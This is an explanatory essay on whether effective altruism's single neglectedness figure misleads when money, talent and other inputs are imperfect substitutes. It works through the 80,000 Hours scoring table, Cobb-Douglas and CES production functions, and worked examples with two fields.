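# Complementary inputs and the single neglectedness figure: when one total of money, researchers, compute and attention misleads

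## What does a single neglectedness figure measure, and how is it calculated?

The importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework is a method for comparing problems such as malaria, factory farming and pandemics by how much good an extra dollar or worker would do on each. Its users are mostly funders and career advisers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited resources. Importance means how much good solving the problem would do. Tractability means how easily more effort leads to progress on it. Neglectedness means how few resources already go to it. People usually report neglectedness as one number, such as the money the world spends on the problem each year.

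A single neglectedness figure represents a mix of resources. Work on almost any problem uses money, people's time, equipment and some public attention, and one of these is often useless without the others. Critics object that a single total hides which of them is missing. To judge that objection, we need to know fairly exactly what the total is supposed to measure and how people calculate it.

### Three fractions that cancel

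Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an entry in the reference pages of effective altruism's main discussion site. GiveWell Labs later became Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that now goes by the name Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky's version was informal. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, worked out a quantitative one, and the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours adopted it. That version defines each factor as a fraction:

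- importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % more resources
- neglectedness = % more resources ÷ one extra person or dollar

Multiplying the three fractions together cancels "% of the problem solved" and "% more resources", leaving the good done per extra person or dollar. People deciding where to give money or work need to know this quantity, and the fractions split it into parts that are easier to estimate.

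Suppose that eliminating a certain disease would save 1 million years of healthy life, so each percentage point solved is worth 10,000 years. Suppose also that 1% more resources would solve 0.1% of the problem, and that the world spends $10 million a year on it. An extra $100,000 is then a 1% increase, which saves 10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000 years of healthy life, or one year for every $100. If the world instead spent $1 billion a year and the other assumptions stayed the same, a 1% increase would cost $10 million and each year of healthy life would cost $10,000, so an extra dollar would do a hundredth as much good.

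### Why the total should matter

The hundredfold drop came from holding tractability fixed while the total changed, and nothing in the algebra guarantees that. Write T for the total resources on a problem, f(T) for the fraction of the problem that those resources solve, and B for the good done by solving all of it. One more unit of resources does B × f′(T) of good, where f′(T) is the slope of the curve at T. The framework rewrites this as

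B × [T × f′(T)] × [1/T]

which is the same quantity multiplied and divided by T. The middle bracket is tractability and the last is neglectedness. Since the two T's cancel, the identity holds for any smooth curve whatever, and so it cannot by itself give a reason to prefer neglected problems. If each extra dollar solved the same amount of the problem as the one before, for instance, the middle bracket would grow in step with T and wipe out the effect of the last one. The total would then be irrelevant.

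The case for using 1/T rests on the assumption that returns are roughly logarithmic. If f(T) = k ln T, for some constant k, then the slope is k/T, the middle bracket is k, and one more unit is worth kB/T. For two problems with the same k and B, the value of an extra unit is therefore proportional to 1/T. Doubling resources solves the same share of the problem, about 0.69k, whether spending rises from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. This fits how 80,000 Hours measures tractability (which it calls "solvability"), by estimating what share of the problem a doubling of effort would solve.

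80,000 Hours' *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver* explicitly assumes that returns diminish "approximately logarithmically", so the 100th person on a problem is likely to make a much larger difference than the 10,000th. If marginal returns are exactly proportional to 1/T, the difference is 100 times larger. The usual explanation is that people take the easiest opportunities first. That explains why returns diminish, but not why they would do so logarithmically rather than along some other curve.

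Cotton-Barratt has two arguments for this shape. One concerns a single problem of unknown difficulty. Suppose nobody knows whether a solution will take $1 million or $1 billion of work. If each doubling of total effort is about as likely as the last to bring the solution, then the next dollar's chance of success is k/z, where k is a constant and z is everything spent so far. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt multiplies this by the benefit B to get kB/z, in which k corresponds to tractability, B to importance and 1/z to neglectedness. He had not set out to reproduce the three factors, and he takes the match as some evidence that they are robust. It seems fairly weak evidence, because the assumption about difficulty already implies the 1/z. The derivation is more useful for showing what one has to believe for the framework to work.

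For rough estimates Cotton-Barratt recommends a version that uses annual spending, R, in place of the cumulative total:

value per extra dollar = p × B ÷ (R × ln(y/z))

Here B is the benefit per year of having a solution, and p is the probability of success by the time total spending reaches some larger amount y. In his example, nuclear fusion, spending is $5 billion a year, the benefit is $1,000 billion a year, and there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches a hundred times its present level (ln 100 is about 4.6). An extra dollar then returns about $22. The formula also shows why he thinks tractability often matters less than the other two factors. Guesses about how much work remains enter only through a logarithm, so even a large error there seldom changes the answer by more than a factor of ten or so. Spending, R, is outside the logarithm, so a tenfold error in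 R changes the result tenfold.

His other argument concerns whole fields, such as an area of research with many separate questions. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt assumes that the difficulty of the questions varies over several orders of magnitude, with about as many questions at each level, and that harder questions are not systematically more valuable. Suppose ten questions cost $1,000 each, ten cost $10,000 each and ten cost $100,000 each. Researchers who start with the easiest questions will answer the first ten for $10,000, the next ten for another $100,000 and the last ten for another $1 million. Each roughly tenfold increase in total spending answers ten more questions, so progress grows with the logarithm of spending.

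This pattern holds under some changes in how researchers choose their questions, but not all. In a spreadsheet model with 100 questions, each 5% harder than the one before, Cotton-Barratt had researchers work on all the questions at once, with equal effort on each. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units of investment, the value of the next unit fell by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 for a logarithmic curve. With 200 questions spread over a wider range of difficulty, it fell by a factor of 1.9. He expects the approximation to be worst near the beginning and end of a field, and he excludes fields in which one discovery is far more valuable than all the others. So 1/T is a sensible default for a broad, partly developed field when little else is known about it. It is a poorer guide to fields that barely exist yet, which are the ones that score as most neglected.

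### One total, several inputs

All of this treats T as an amount of one thing. Work on a problem usually needs several kinds of resources, which economists call inputs. Cotton-Barratt's formula has a single z, although he notes in passing that not all resources are monetary, that only a limited number of people are willing to work on a given problem, and that labour is less flexible than money.

A delivery firm, for example, has vans and drivers among its inputs. Its production function gives the number of parcels it delivers in a day for each combination of vans and drivers. The marginal return to a van is the number of extra parcels the firm would deliver if it added one van and changed nothing else. Diesel vans and petrol vans are substitutes because the firm can easily use more of one in place of the other. Vans and drivers are complements because each is of little use without the other.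 A firm with ten vans and ten drivers gains almost nothing from an eleventh van until it hires somebody to drive it. Many pairs of inputs fall somewhere between these two cases, and economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure where.

The ITN formula works with any input, provided that the extra unit and the total are of the same kind. If 200 people work on a problem, one more is a 0.5% increase. If the same problem has a budget of $40 million, one more dollar is a 0.0000025% increase. Both figures are correct, and a prospective researcher could use the first while a donor used the second. Combining people and dollars into one neglectedness score for the problem, however, requires an exchange rate between them.

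### The 80,000 Hours scoring table

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which Robert Wiblin first published in 2016, gives the fullest published instructions for calculating a neglectedness score. The scale is logarithmic because problems differ so much in funding. By 80,000 Hours' figures, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on factory farming, a ratio of more than 1,000. Two points on the scale represent a tenfold difference, so users can add the scores for the three factors instead of multiplying the underlying values.

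| Annual spending | Full-time staff | Active supporters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 or less | 1 or less | 1,000 or less | 12 |
| $1 million | 10 | 10,000 | 10 |
| $10 million | 100 | 100,000 | 8 |
| $100 million | 1,000 | 1 million | 6 |
| $1 billion | 10,000 | 10 million | 4 |
| $10 billion | 100,000 | 100 million | 2 |
| $100 billion | 1 million | 1 billion | 0 |

(Confusingly, 80,000 Hours heads the score column "Crowdedness Score", though a high score means that a problem is neglected.)

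Each row of the table treats three different quantities as equivalent, which implies exchange rates between them. A problem gets a 6 if it has $100 million a year, 1,000 full-time staff or 1 million active supporters, so one full-time worker counts as much as $100,000 a year or 1,000 supporters, and one supporter counts as much as $100 a year. The rates are the same in every row, so they apply to small and large problems alike. 80,000 Hours does not say where they come from. $100,000 is at least the right order of magnitude for the yearly cost of employing someone, but the $100 for a supporter is harder to interpret, since it has to cover both people who sign petitions and people who organise marches. Compute and laboratory equipment have no column, so they count only through the money spent on them.

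Two further conventions affect the score. First, 80,000 Hours usually counts only "direct effort", the work of people consciously trying to solve the problem. For example, little money goes specifically to preventing ageing, while biomedical research in general gets far more and has probably produced most of the progress. 80,000 Hours leaves that wider research out of the neglectedness score and accounts for it under tractability instead, reasoning that doubling the direct effort will achieve less where others have already tried the promising approaches. The two scores therefore should be read together. Second, because obscure problems usually attract someone's attention, 80,000 Hours assumes spending of at least $1 million a year unless it has searched thoroughly, which in practice caps the score at 10.

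### When the columns disagree

Most problems have money, staff and supporters all at once, and the table's columns for these inputs will often give different scores. 80,000 Hours says to use the column with the lowest score, because that is where most of the total resources are. A low score means a crowded problem, so the lowest score belongs to the most abundant input, measured at the table's own exchange rates.

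With M for annual spending in dollars, L for full-time staff and A for active supporters, the rule comes to this:

T = the largest of M, $100,000 × L and $100 × A

score = 22 − 2 log₁₀ T

The total is therefore the largest of three amounts rather than their sum. This makes little difference to the score, because the sum is at most three times the largest amount, and a factor of three is a little under one point on the scale.

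80,000 Hours' worked example of the rule contains a mistake. It gives a problem with $10 billion a year and 1,000 full-time staff a score of "4, not 6", because the money dominates. The 6 for 1,000 staff matches the table, but the table gives $10 billion a 2 and $1 billion a 4. Either the sum of money or the score is wrong, and the discrepancy was still on the live page in August 2026. It does not affect the logic of the rule, but two points represent a factor of ten, so anyone who calibrated their own scores on the example would be off by that much.

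A decent reason for taking the largest amount is that the columns overlap, because spending already includes salaries. If an organisation has a $100 million budget and employs 1,000 people at $100,000 each, the table shows the same resources twice, once as dollars and once as staff. Adding the columns would double the total.

The overlap is incomplete, however. Volunteers draw no salary, academics may work on a problem while a university's general budget pays them, and supporters mostly cost nothing. In those cases the smaller columns include resources that the largest one leaves out, and the rule discards them. The score also doesn't reflect the mix of resources. A problem with $10 billion a year gets a 2 whether 10 people or 100,000 work on it full-time. That loss of detail may be tolerable when estimating a total, but someone deciding whether to give money to the problem or work on it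 would presumably want to know how many people already work on it.

### What the figure is for

The framework's promoters do not present it as a finished estimate. 80,000 Hours' *Which global problems do you think are most pressing?*, part of a career-planning course, recommends comparing problems on the three factors as "one starting point". 80,000 Hours considers it sensible to compare interventions directly where studies have measured what they achieve per dollar. It made the scoring system for areas where such studies are scarce, such as political advocacy and original research.

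Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) gives the example of cancer and tuberculosis. Cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths and gets roughly 100 times as much research funding, over $80 billion a year against $800 million. In the 80,000 Hours table, those sums give neglectedness scores of about 0.2 for cancer and 4.2 for tuberculosis. If deaths are the measure of importance, cancer scores 1.8 points higher on importance. With tractability assumed equal, tuberculosis research comes out 2.2 points ahead overall, so an extra dollar there does about 12 times as much good. 80,000 Hours claims reasonable confidence in a ranking only when the combined scores differ by 4 points or more, and treats a difference of 3 points or fewer as a close call. Once importance is counted, the hundredfold funding gap makes tuberculosis research worth a closer look but doesn't settle which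 cause ranks higher.

The method is also well suited to comparing cancer and tuberculosis research. In *ITN 201*, Lizka finds quick ITN estimates useful for comparing well-defined, fairly narrow problems of a similar kind, such as malaria and diabetes, and would give them less weight the less a comparison fits that description. Cancer and tuberculosis research probably turn money into staff, equipment and results in much the same way, so comparing their budgets misses few differences between them.

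Coefficient Giving uses the three factors to decide which causes to study more closely. Its staff begin with a shallow investigation, reading background material and interviewing experts to learn what the problem is, what could be done about it and who else is working on it. If a cause still looks promising, they review the literature, outline a strategy and sometimes make a few exploratory grants. Coefficient Giving launches a fund only after these steps, and it holds off on entering some areas if it cannot find the right person to lead the work.

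## What is the objection from complementary inputs, and who has made it?

Coefficient Giving's staff sometimes have money for a new area and nobody suitable to lead the work. More money would then achieve little, while the right person could achieve a lot. A figure for the total resources in the area shows neither fact. The objection from complementary inputs generalises from cases like this one:

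1. Work on a problem needs several inputs, such as money, skilled people, equipment and public attention.
2. These inputs replace one another only imperfectly.
3. What one more unit of an input achieves therefore depends on how much of each input is already there, and not just on the total.
4. Two problems can have the same total but very different mixes of inputs.
5. So two problems with equal totals can differ greatly in what an extra researcher or an extra dollar achieves.

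The argument depends mostly on step 2. If money and labour were perfect substitutes, like diesel and petrol vans, one could convert all the labour into dollars at a fixed rate and lose nothing by adding it up. The conclusion is fairly modest, claiming only that equal totals *can* mislead. How often they do, and by how much, depends on how poorly the inputs replace each other in practice, which the argument does not establish.

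The objection rarely appears in full in one place. DirectedEvolution (2019), in *Review of ITN Critiques*, sorted about a dozen essays on the framework under headings such as diminishing returns, double counting and competing definitions, but had no heading for complementary inputs. The main statements of the objection are a remark in brackets, a comment under someone else's essay and a short anonymous post.

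### Talent gaps and funding gaps

The remark in brackets comes from Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. In *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*, Todd (2015) argued that too many effective altruists were "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. He thought the movement had looked for and found causes short of money, but had overlooked causes short of people. He defined a cause as short of a type of talent if one more paid worker with that talent would bring much more progress than a donation equal to the worker's salary.

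Todd distinguishes a shortage of people from a shortage of money, even though a cause short of workers could raise salaries, because "labour and capital aren't perfect substitutes". He adds that labour comes in many types. He accepts that money can always be turned into talent at some rate, but in some causes the rate is very poor, because employers would have to pay unusually high salaries or wait years for people to train.

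He also suggests why higher pay might not help much. Suppose a funder hires ordinary computer scientists, who don't care about the risks of AI, to research those risks. The funder will struggle to tell from day to day whether they are making progress, so in practice only people who care about the subject are worth hiring, and there are few of them. Malaria nets and cash transfers mostly avoid this problem because donors can check the results.

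Todd's evidence for poor conversion rates was weak. 80,000 Hours had asked four biomedical professors how much yearly funding they would give up to gain one outstanding researcher. The lowest answer was around £100,000, and two of the four gave figures in the millions. But the question was about outstanding researchers rather than average ones, and the trade was hypothetical.

Later surveys supported the same conclusion, with a similar weakness. In 2017 and 2018 the median leader of an effective altruist organisation said they would give up several hundred thousand dollars in donations to keep a recent junior hire, and millions to keep a senior one. 80,000 Hours' *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on...* (2018) addresses readers' question of why, if new staff were worth so much, the organisations had hired only 30 to 50 people over the past year.

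One of Todd's examples bears on the neglectedness score, though he was not writing about it. Open Philanthropy had looked into climate policy and energy and concluded that the area was not very short of money. Karnofsky nevertheless told Todd that talented people should consider going into it, and Todd adds in his post that the large pools of funding might create greater opportunities for them. *Against neglectedness*, an essay that was on the EA Forum by June 2018, criticizes 80,000 Hours' own profile of climate change for listing the US government's $8 billion a year in funding among the arguments against working on the problem. Listing it seems sensible for a donor, but the $8 billion might well be a reason for a policy analyst looking for a job to go into the field.

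### Effective resources

Under *Against neglectedness*, a commenter who appears to have worked for 80,000 Hours wondered whether one could measure the resources on a problem in a way that took account of the mix:

Effective Resources = Funding^0.5 × Talent^0.5

This is a Cobb-Douglas production function, the standard textbook rule for combining labour and capital. Its general form is

u = A × L^a × K^(1−a)

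where u is output, L is labour, K is capital and A is a measure of productivity. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly output responds to labour. If a is 0.5, a 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.5%, and so does a 1% increase in capital. Because the formula multiplies the inputs, output is zero if either is missing. Quadrupling one input alone doubles output, whereas doubling both is enough to do the same.

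The commenter wanted to capture cases in which funding has grown faster than talent, making an extra person more valuable. Suppose a problem starts with 100 units of funding and 100 of talent. Effective resources are 100, and one more unit of talent adds about 0.5. If funding then rises to 400, effective resources double to 200 and one more unit of talent adds about 1. The plain total rises from 200 to 500, so on the usual assumption that marginal returns are inversely proportional to the total, an extra person would be worth only 40% as much as before.

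After the funding increase, an extra person adds more to effective resources, but each further unit of effective resources may add less progress on the problem. If progress follows the logarithm of effective resources, the two effects cancel exactly, and the extra person is worth as much as before. The plain total is still wrong in that case, because it shows a 60% fall in the person's value.

80,000 Hours did not build the suggestion into its scoring table, which still goes by whichever of money, staff and supporters is most abundant.

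### Malaria nets and carbon dioxide

The fullest statement of the objection is an anonymous EA Forum post, *A formalization of negelectness and it’s implications* (original spelling). The post argues that if a field has lots of money and not much talent, people shouldn't lump the two together and call the field "somewhat neglected", but should conclude that it needs talent next.

The post illustrates this with a Cobb-Douglas function in which A is 100 and a is 0.5. The numbers are invented, and the author assumes that one unit of output does the same amount of good in either field.

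| | Malaria nets | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 100 | 30 |
| Labour | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 110 | 60 |
| Output | 3,162 | 3,000 |
| Marginal return to labour | 158 | 50 |
| Marginal return to capital | 15.8 | 50 |

Output is 100 × √(10 × 100), or 3,162, for malaria nets and 100 × √(30 × 30), or 3,000, for carbon dioxide. In a Cobb-Douglas function, the marginal return to an input (the slope) is the input's exponent times output, divided by the amount of the input. For labour on malaria nets, this is 0.5 × 3,162 ÷ 10, or 158. (Adding a whole unit of labour would yield about 154, because the return falls slightly as labour is added.) The author reports only the 158, as the highest of the four marginal returns, but the same formula gives the other three.

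Carbon dioxide has a smaller total than malaria nets, 60 against 110. With importance and tractability equal, the ITN framework therefore implies that any extra resource would achieve about 1.8 times as much on carbon dioxide. Extra capital does achieve more there, although the true factor is 3.2, but an extra worker achieves 3.2 times as much on malaria nets.

No exchange rate between labour and capital can make the total rank the two problems correctly for both inputs, because labour does more good on malaria nets and capital does more good on carbon dioxide, while a total can only put the problems in one order. If each unit of labour counts as 3.5 units of capital instead of one, both problems have a total of 135 and count as equally neglected, but their marginal returns differ as much as before. If labour counts for more than that, malaria nets have the smaller total, and the ranking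 is right for labour but wrong for capital.

A defender of the framework could object that the example leaves out diminishing returns to the problem as a whole. In this version of the Cobb-Douglas function, marginal returns depend only on the ratio of capital to labour, so a malaria programme ten times the size, with 1,000 units of capital and 100 of labour, would still gain 158 from another worker. The objection is fair, but correcting for it changes little. If good done grows with the logarithm of output, an extra worker is worth 3 times as much on malaria nets, and an extra unit of capital is worth 3.3 times as much on carbon dioxide.

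The author's own rule of thumb, that most resources should go where the inputs are most unequal, all else being equal, is less secure. Only the scarce input should go to the unbalanced problem, but in the example, following the rule would send capital as well as labour to malaria nets, where capital does less than a third as much good as it would on carbon dioxide.

The example also shows a slip in Todd's definition of a talent gap. For economists, Todd restates the definition in terms of elasticities, which measure the percentage change in output from a 1% change in an input. In a Cobb-Douglas function the elasticities are the exponents, so they stay the same whatever the mix of inputs. Malaria nets have an elasticity of 0.5 for both inputs, even though one more unit of labour is worth ten times as much as one more unit of capital. Taken literally, the restated definition implies that malaria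 nets have no talent gap. His plain version compares the value of a worker with the value of the worker's salary, so it implies a gap unless a unit of labour costs ten times as much as a unit of capital.

### Talent is also several inputs

Separating money from talent may leave the same problem within talent, since a cause can have plenty of talented people and still lack the ones it needs. Todd's 2015 definition referred to a *type* of talent, but many readers took away the broader claim that effective altruism was short of talent. His organisation, 80,000 Hours, published a correction in November 2018, *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*, explaining that fields are rarely short of talent in general and are usually short of particular skills and abilities.

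A talent gap may be evidence that most people can't easily contribute, because more specific profiles are harder to fill. The old phrase had suggested instead that any capable person could help. *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* also points out that the phrase made people who failed to get jobs sound untalented, when they might be very talented in other ways.

According to *The career and the community* (2019), this confusion left a number of talented people, particularly recent graduates without much experience, unable to find jobs in effective altruism and disillusioned with the movement. 80,000 Hours added a warning to the top of Todd's original post in April 2019, advising readers to think about the specific skills that particular problems lack.

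This refinement counts against the two-input formula as well as the single total. A formula with one entry for talent treats a machine-learning researcher and an accountant as interchangeable, much as the total treats researchers and dollars. One could add a separate input for each skill, but somebody would then have to estimate how much of each a problem already has, and it isn't obvious when to stop adding inputs.

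### Different causes, different gaps

People also lost information by averaging over causes. In May 2018 effective altruists were arguing about whether the movement as a whole needed money or talent more. Spartz (2018), in *“EA” doesn’t have a talent gap. Different causes have different gaps*, thought that both sides were right about different causes, and offered rough estimates for each:

| Cause | People needed | Money needed |
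|---|---|---|
| Global poverty | about 10 | about $86 million |
| Animal rights | 100 or more | depends on the donor's views |
| Artificial intelligence | about 50 | little |
| Organisations serving the whole movement | about 20 | depends on the donor's views |

On these figures, somebody worried about poverty should probably earn to give. Spartz calculates that filling that gap would take 1,720 people, each donating half of a $100,000 salary. Somebody worried about AI should probably work on it directly instead.

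Spartz was not very confident in the numbers, which mostly reflect vacancies and possible new charities within effective altruism. As one commenter objected, the world could use more than ten additional development economists. Todd agreed in the comments that each cause had different needs, and again preferred to name the skill that was in short supply. He wrote that AI safety, unlike global poverty, was very short of people with deep expertise in machine learning.

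Animal welfare shows how quickly the scarce input can change. In 2015 Todd named factory farming as the main exception to his thesis, because the charities had many keen volunteers and too little money to employ them. By 2018 Spartz's table listed it as the cause most in need of people. Lewis Bollard, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants in the area, had explained the change in a September 2017 interview. He said money had been the bigger gap until Open Philanthropy and other large donors arrived about eighteen months or two years earlier, and talent had been the bigger gap since. The new money would have made the problem look less neglected in an annual score, but it probably made the cause more attractive to somebody hoping to work at an animal charity.

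Another commenter suggested instead that animal charities' shortage of talent may largely be a shortage of money, because most of them pay poorly even by nonprofit standards. If so, donors could still have closed the gap by funding better salaries, and money and talent were closer substitutes than their separate labels suggest.

The same kind of averaging can happen within a cause. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* (Linsefors and Ace, 2023) is about totals taken over different approaches to a problem, rather than over different inputs. A problem might have the right balance of money and staff while almost everybody pursues the same idea.

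### Increasing returns and all-or-nothing problems

Critics often make two other objections to neglectedness alongside this one. Both concern the shape of the curve relating total resources to progress, and would apply even if work needed only one input.

One objection is that returns may increase while a field is small. The anonymous post on malaria nets also includes this objection. With more people in a field, each can specialise, and universities may start teaching a subject only once enough people study it. *Concave and convex altruism* describes diminishing and increasing returns using "impact functions", by analogy with the production functions of firms. On a concave curve, each extra unit of input adds less than the last, which is the assumption behind neglectedness. On a convex curve, it adds more.

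The two objections lead to different advice. If returns are increasing, a very small field may be a poor choice for both donors and workers. If inputs are complements, the same field can be a poor choice for donors but an excellent one for workers, or the reverse.

The other objection concerns problems that pay off only when somebody finishes them, such as developing a vaccine or eliminating an infectious disease. *Against neglectedness* calls these "clustered value problems". If a breakthrough takes a fixed amount of work, the last hour is as necessary as the first, so early contributions have no special value. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, also discusses these problems as part of a more general worry. People want to know whether more resources would allow more promising work to go ahead, but they usually count the people or dollars already involved because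 that is easier. Oesterheld argues that it is difficult to infer the answer from the count, since the curves of diminishing returns differ in scale and shape.

The all-or-nothing objection applies mainly when people know roughly how much work remains. Cotton-Barratt's derivation for problems of unknown difficulty also assumes that the benefit comes only with a solution, yet it still favours problems on which people have spent less.

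*Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework*, posted in October 2025, offers a general defence against objections about the shape of the returns curve. The formal version of the framework works with any curve, so a user who expects high set-up costs can draw one that starts flat. This handles increasing returns and all-or-nothing problems for anyone who knows the curve, though the post concedes that people rarely do. The defence doesn't help with complementary inputs, because the curve still has only one axis for resources. In the malaria example, 100 units of capital and 10 of labour produce 3,162 units of output, while 55 of each would produce 5,500. Both mixes add up to 110, and no curve can give two different outputs for the same total.

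## How do marginal returns depend on whether inputs can replace each other?

How misleading a single total is depends on how easily the inputs can replace each other. *A formalization of negelectness and it’s implications* uses a Cobb-Douglas function in its malaria example and gives no reason for that choice. Another function could have given quite different marginal returns for the same capital and labour. If capital and labour were perfect substitutes, for example, an extra worker would add the same output in both fields, instead of 3.2 times as much on malaria nets.

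### A number for substitution

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which John Hicks introduced in 1932. Imagine a charity that gradually gives up staff and spends more on equipment and outside services, while keeping its output the same. As staff become scarcer, each further one costs more to replace. σ measures how slowly the terms worsen:

σ = % change in the ratio of money to labour ÷ % change in the marginal return to labour relative to money

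Having 10% more money per unit of labour makes labour about 5% more valuable relative to money if σ is 2, and about 21% more valuable if σ is 0.5. Perfect substitutes have an infinite σ, so their relative value never changes. When σ is 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, and a surplus of either one adds nothing.

In real work σ may well change with the mix of inputs. The CES function (short for "constant elasticity of substitution") keeps it the same at every mix, which is a simplification, but one that lets us vary σ and hold everything else still. Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced the function in 1961, and economists took it up at once, as Biddle (2020) recounts in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*. It combines the amounts of the inputs, x₁, x₂ and so on, into one quantity of effective resources, R:

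R = (Σ aᵢxᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

The a's are weights that add up to 1. The exponent ρ is another way to express σ that is easier to calculate with. A ρ of 0.5 means a σ of 2, and a ρ of −1 means a σ of 0.5. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the same function in terms of σ, with researchers and computing power as the inputs.

Three simpler rules are special cases of it. *Ranking via Arrow-Debreu Equilibrium* (2009) lists them for a consumer choosing between goods, but the algebra is the same for inputs:

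- When ρ is 1, R is a weighted sum, and the inputs are perfect substitutes.
- As ρ approaches 0, R approaches the Cobb-Douglas product, and σ approaches 1.
- As ρ falls towards minus infinity, R approaches the smallest of the inputs, and σ approaches 0.

With three or more inputs, the function gives every pair the same σ. This is awkward because a field might easily swap junior researchers for senior ones while neither can replace computing power. Economists usually deal with this by nesting, which here would mean combining the two kinds of researcher using one σ, then combining the result with compute using another. Two inputs are enough for the main results.

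### The return to one input

The ITN framework assumes that progress on a problem grows with the logarithm of the resources going to it. Suppose it grows instead with the logarithm of *effective* resources, so that value is ln R. (The constants for importance and tractability would multiply everything below by the same amount, so they can be left out.) Taking the logarithm of the CES function gives

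ln R = (1/ρ) × ln(Σ aⱼxⱼ^ρ)

To find the marginal return to input i, take the slope with respect to xᵢ. Differentiating xᵢ^ρ brings down a factor of ρ, which cancels the 1/ρ in front:

marginal return to input i = aᵢxᵢ^(ρ−1) ÷ Σ aⱼxⱼ^ρ

This is easier to read as

marginal return to input i = sᵢ/xᵢ, where sᵢ = aᵢxᵢ^ρ ÷ Σ aⱼxⱼ^ρ

Here sᵢ is the input's share of the sum, and the shares of all the inputs add up to 1. So sᵢ divided by the amount of that input replaces the usual 1/T, where T is the total.

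The share is also an elasticity, so 1% more of input i raises R by about sᵢ%. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use such elasticities to model how AI speeds up AI research. They doubt that anyone knows the right production function for that research, but note that they need only the elasticity, which may be measurable anyway. Likewise, for any smooth production function, the return to an input is its elasticity divided by its amount, so a person deciding where to put the next dollar could in principle do without σ. They need σ to work out how the elasticity differs in a field with another mix of inputs, or how it will change as the mix changes.

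An input's return is its share divided by its amount, xᵢ. With perfect substitutes and equal weights, the share is the input's fraction of the total, xᵢ/T, so the return to every input is 1/T, the ordinary neglectedness figure. In the Cobb-Douglas case, each xᵢ^ρ approaches 1, so the share is the weight aᵢ and the return is aᵢ/xᵢ. With fixed proportions, the smallest input has the whole share, so its return is 1 divided by its amount, and the return to every other input is zero.

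### Two fields

Suppose two fields are equally important and equally tractable. Field A has $90 million of money and $10 million of labour. Field B has $30 million of each. "Money" means spending on everything except labour, so that salaries aren't counted twice. Labour is valued at an ordinary salary, so $10 million is 100 people at $100,000 each. Both inputs have a weight of 0.5.

The table gives the marginal return to another $1 million of each input. A return of 0.010 means the extra $1 million raises effective resources by about 1%.

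| Case | σ | A: labour | A: money | B: either input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | infinite | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| Fairly easy substitution | 2 | 0.025 | 0.0083 | 0.017 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 1 | 0.050 | 0.0056 | 0.017 |
| Hard substitution | 0.5 | 0.090 | 0.0011 | 0.017 |
| Fixed proportions | 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 alone |

In the top row, the total gives the right answer. Field A has $100 million and Field B has $60 million, so extra input of any kind does about 1.7 times as much in B.

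The ranking for labour has already reversed by the second row, where someone choosing a job would do 1.5 times as much good in A, the field with more resources, as in B. That advantage grows to 3 times in the Cobb-Douglas case and 5.4 times when σ is 0.5. The ranking for money never reverses, but B's lead over A widens from 1.7 times in the top row to 3 times and then 15 times. A job-seeker who followed the totals would therefore choose the wrong field. A donor who did so would choose the right one but badly underestimate how much the choice mattered.

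Field B's returns hardly change with σ because its inputs are balanced. Each has half the share whatever σ is, so another $1 million of either raises effective resources by about 0.5/30, or 1.7%. The exception is the bottom row, where inputs are used in fixed proportions and another $1 million of labour or money achieves nothing without more of the other. Adding $1 million of both raises effective resources by about 3.3%, which is again 1.7% per $1 million.

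There is a quick way to check the figures for Field A. With equal weights, the return to labour divided by the return to money is

(money ÷ labour)^(1/σ)

Field A has nine times as much money as labour, so this ratio is 9^(1/σ). It is 1 for perfect substitutes, 3 when σ is 2, 9 in the Cobb-Douglas case and 81 when σ is 0.5. The ratio doesn't depend on assuming logarithmic returns, because both inputs affect returns through the same R.

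The ranking for labour reverses once σ falls below about 3.7, which is well into the range that economists would call substitutes. The objection from complementary inputs therefore applies even to substitutes, as long as they are imperfect and the mix is uneven enough. The exact threshold depends on the amounts in this example. It would be 2 if Field B had $20 million of each input instead of $30 million, or about 5.4 if Field A had $95 million of money and $5 million of labour.

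### Two meanings of "complement"

People who call money and talent complements may mean that more money makes an extra worker more useful, or that σ is below 1, which is what Whitfill and Wu mean by "gross complements". Whether the two definitions agree depends on how quickly returns to the field as a whole diminish.

If donors double the money in Field B, where σ is 2, from $30 million to $60 million, an extra unit of labour adds 0.60 units to effective resources instead of 0.50. But effective resources also grow from 30 to about 44, and with logarithmic returns each further unit of them is worth less. The second effect is larger, so the return to labour falls from 0.017 to 0.014.

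In the Cobb-Douglas case these effects cancel exactly, and the return to labour stays at 0.017. When σ is 0.5, the return rises to 0.022. The general result comes from asking how the return to one input changes as another increases:

change in the return to input i per extra unit of input j = −ρ × sᵢsⱼ ÷ (xᵢxⱼ)

This is positive only if ρ is negative, that is, when σ is below 1. So with logarithmic returns, the two meanings of "complement" coincide.

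The commenter who proposed a Cobb-Douglas measure under *Against neglectedness* wanted it to show that new funding can make an extra person more valuable. That result requires choosing a σ below 1 or dropping the logarithm.

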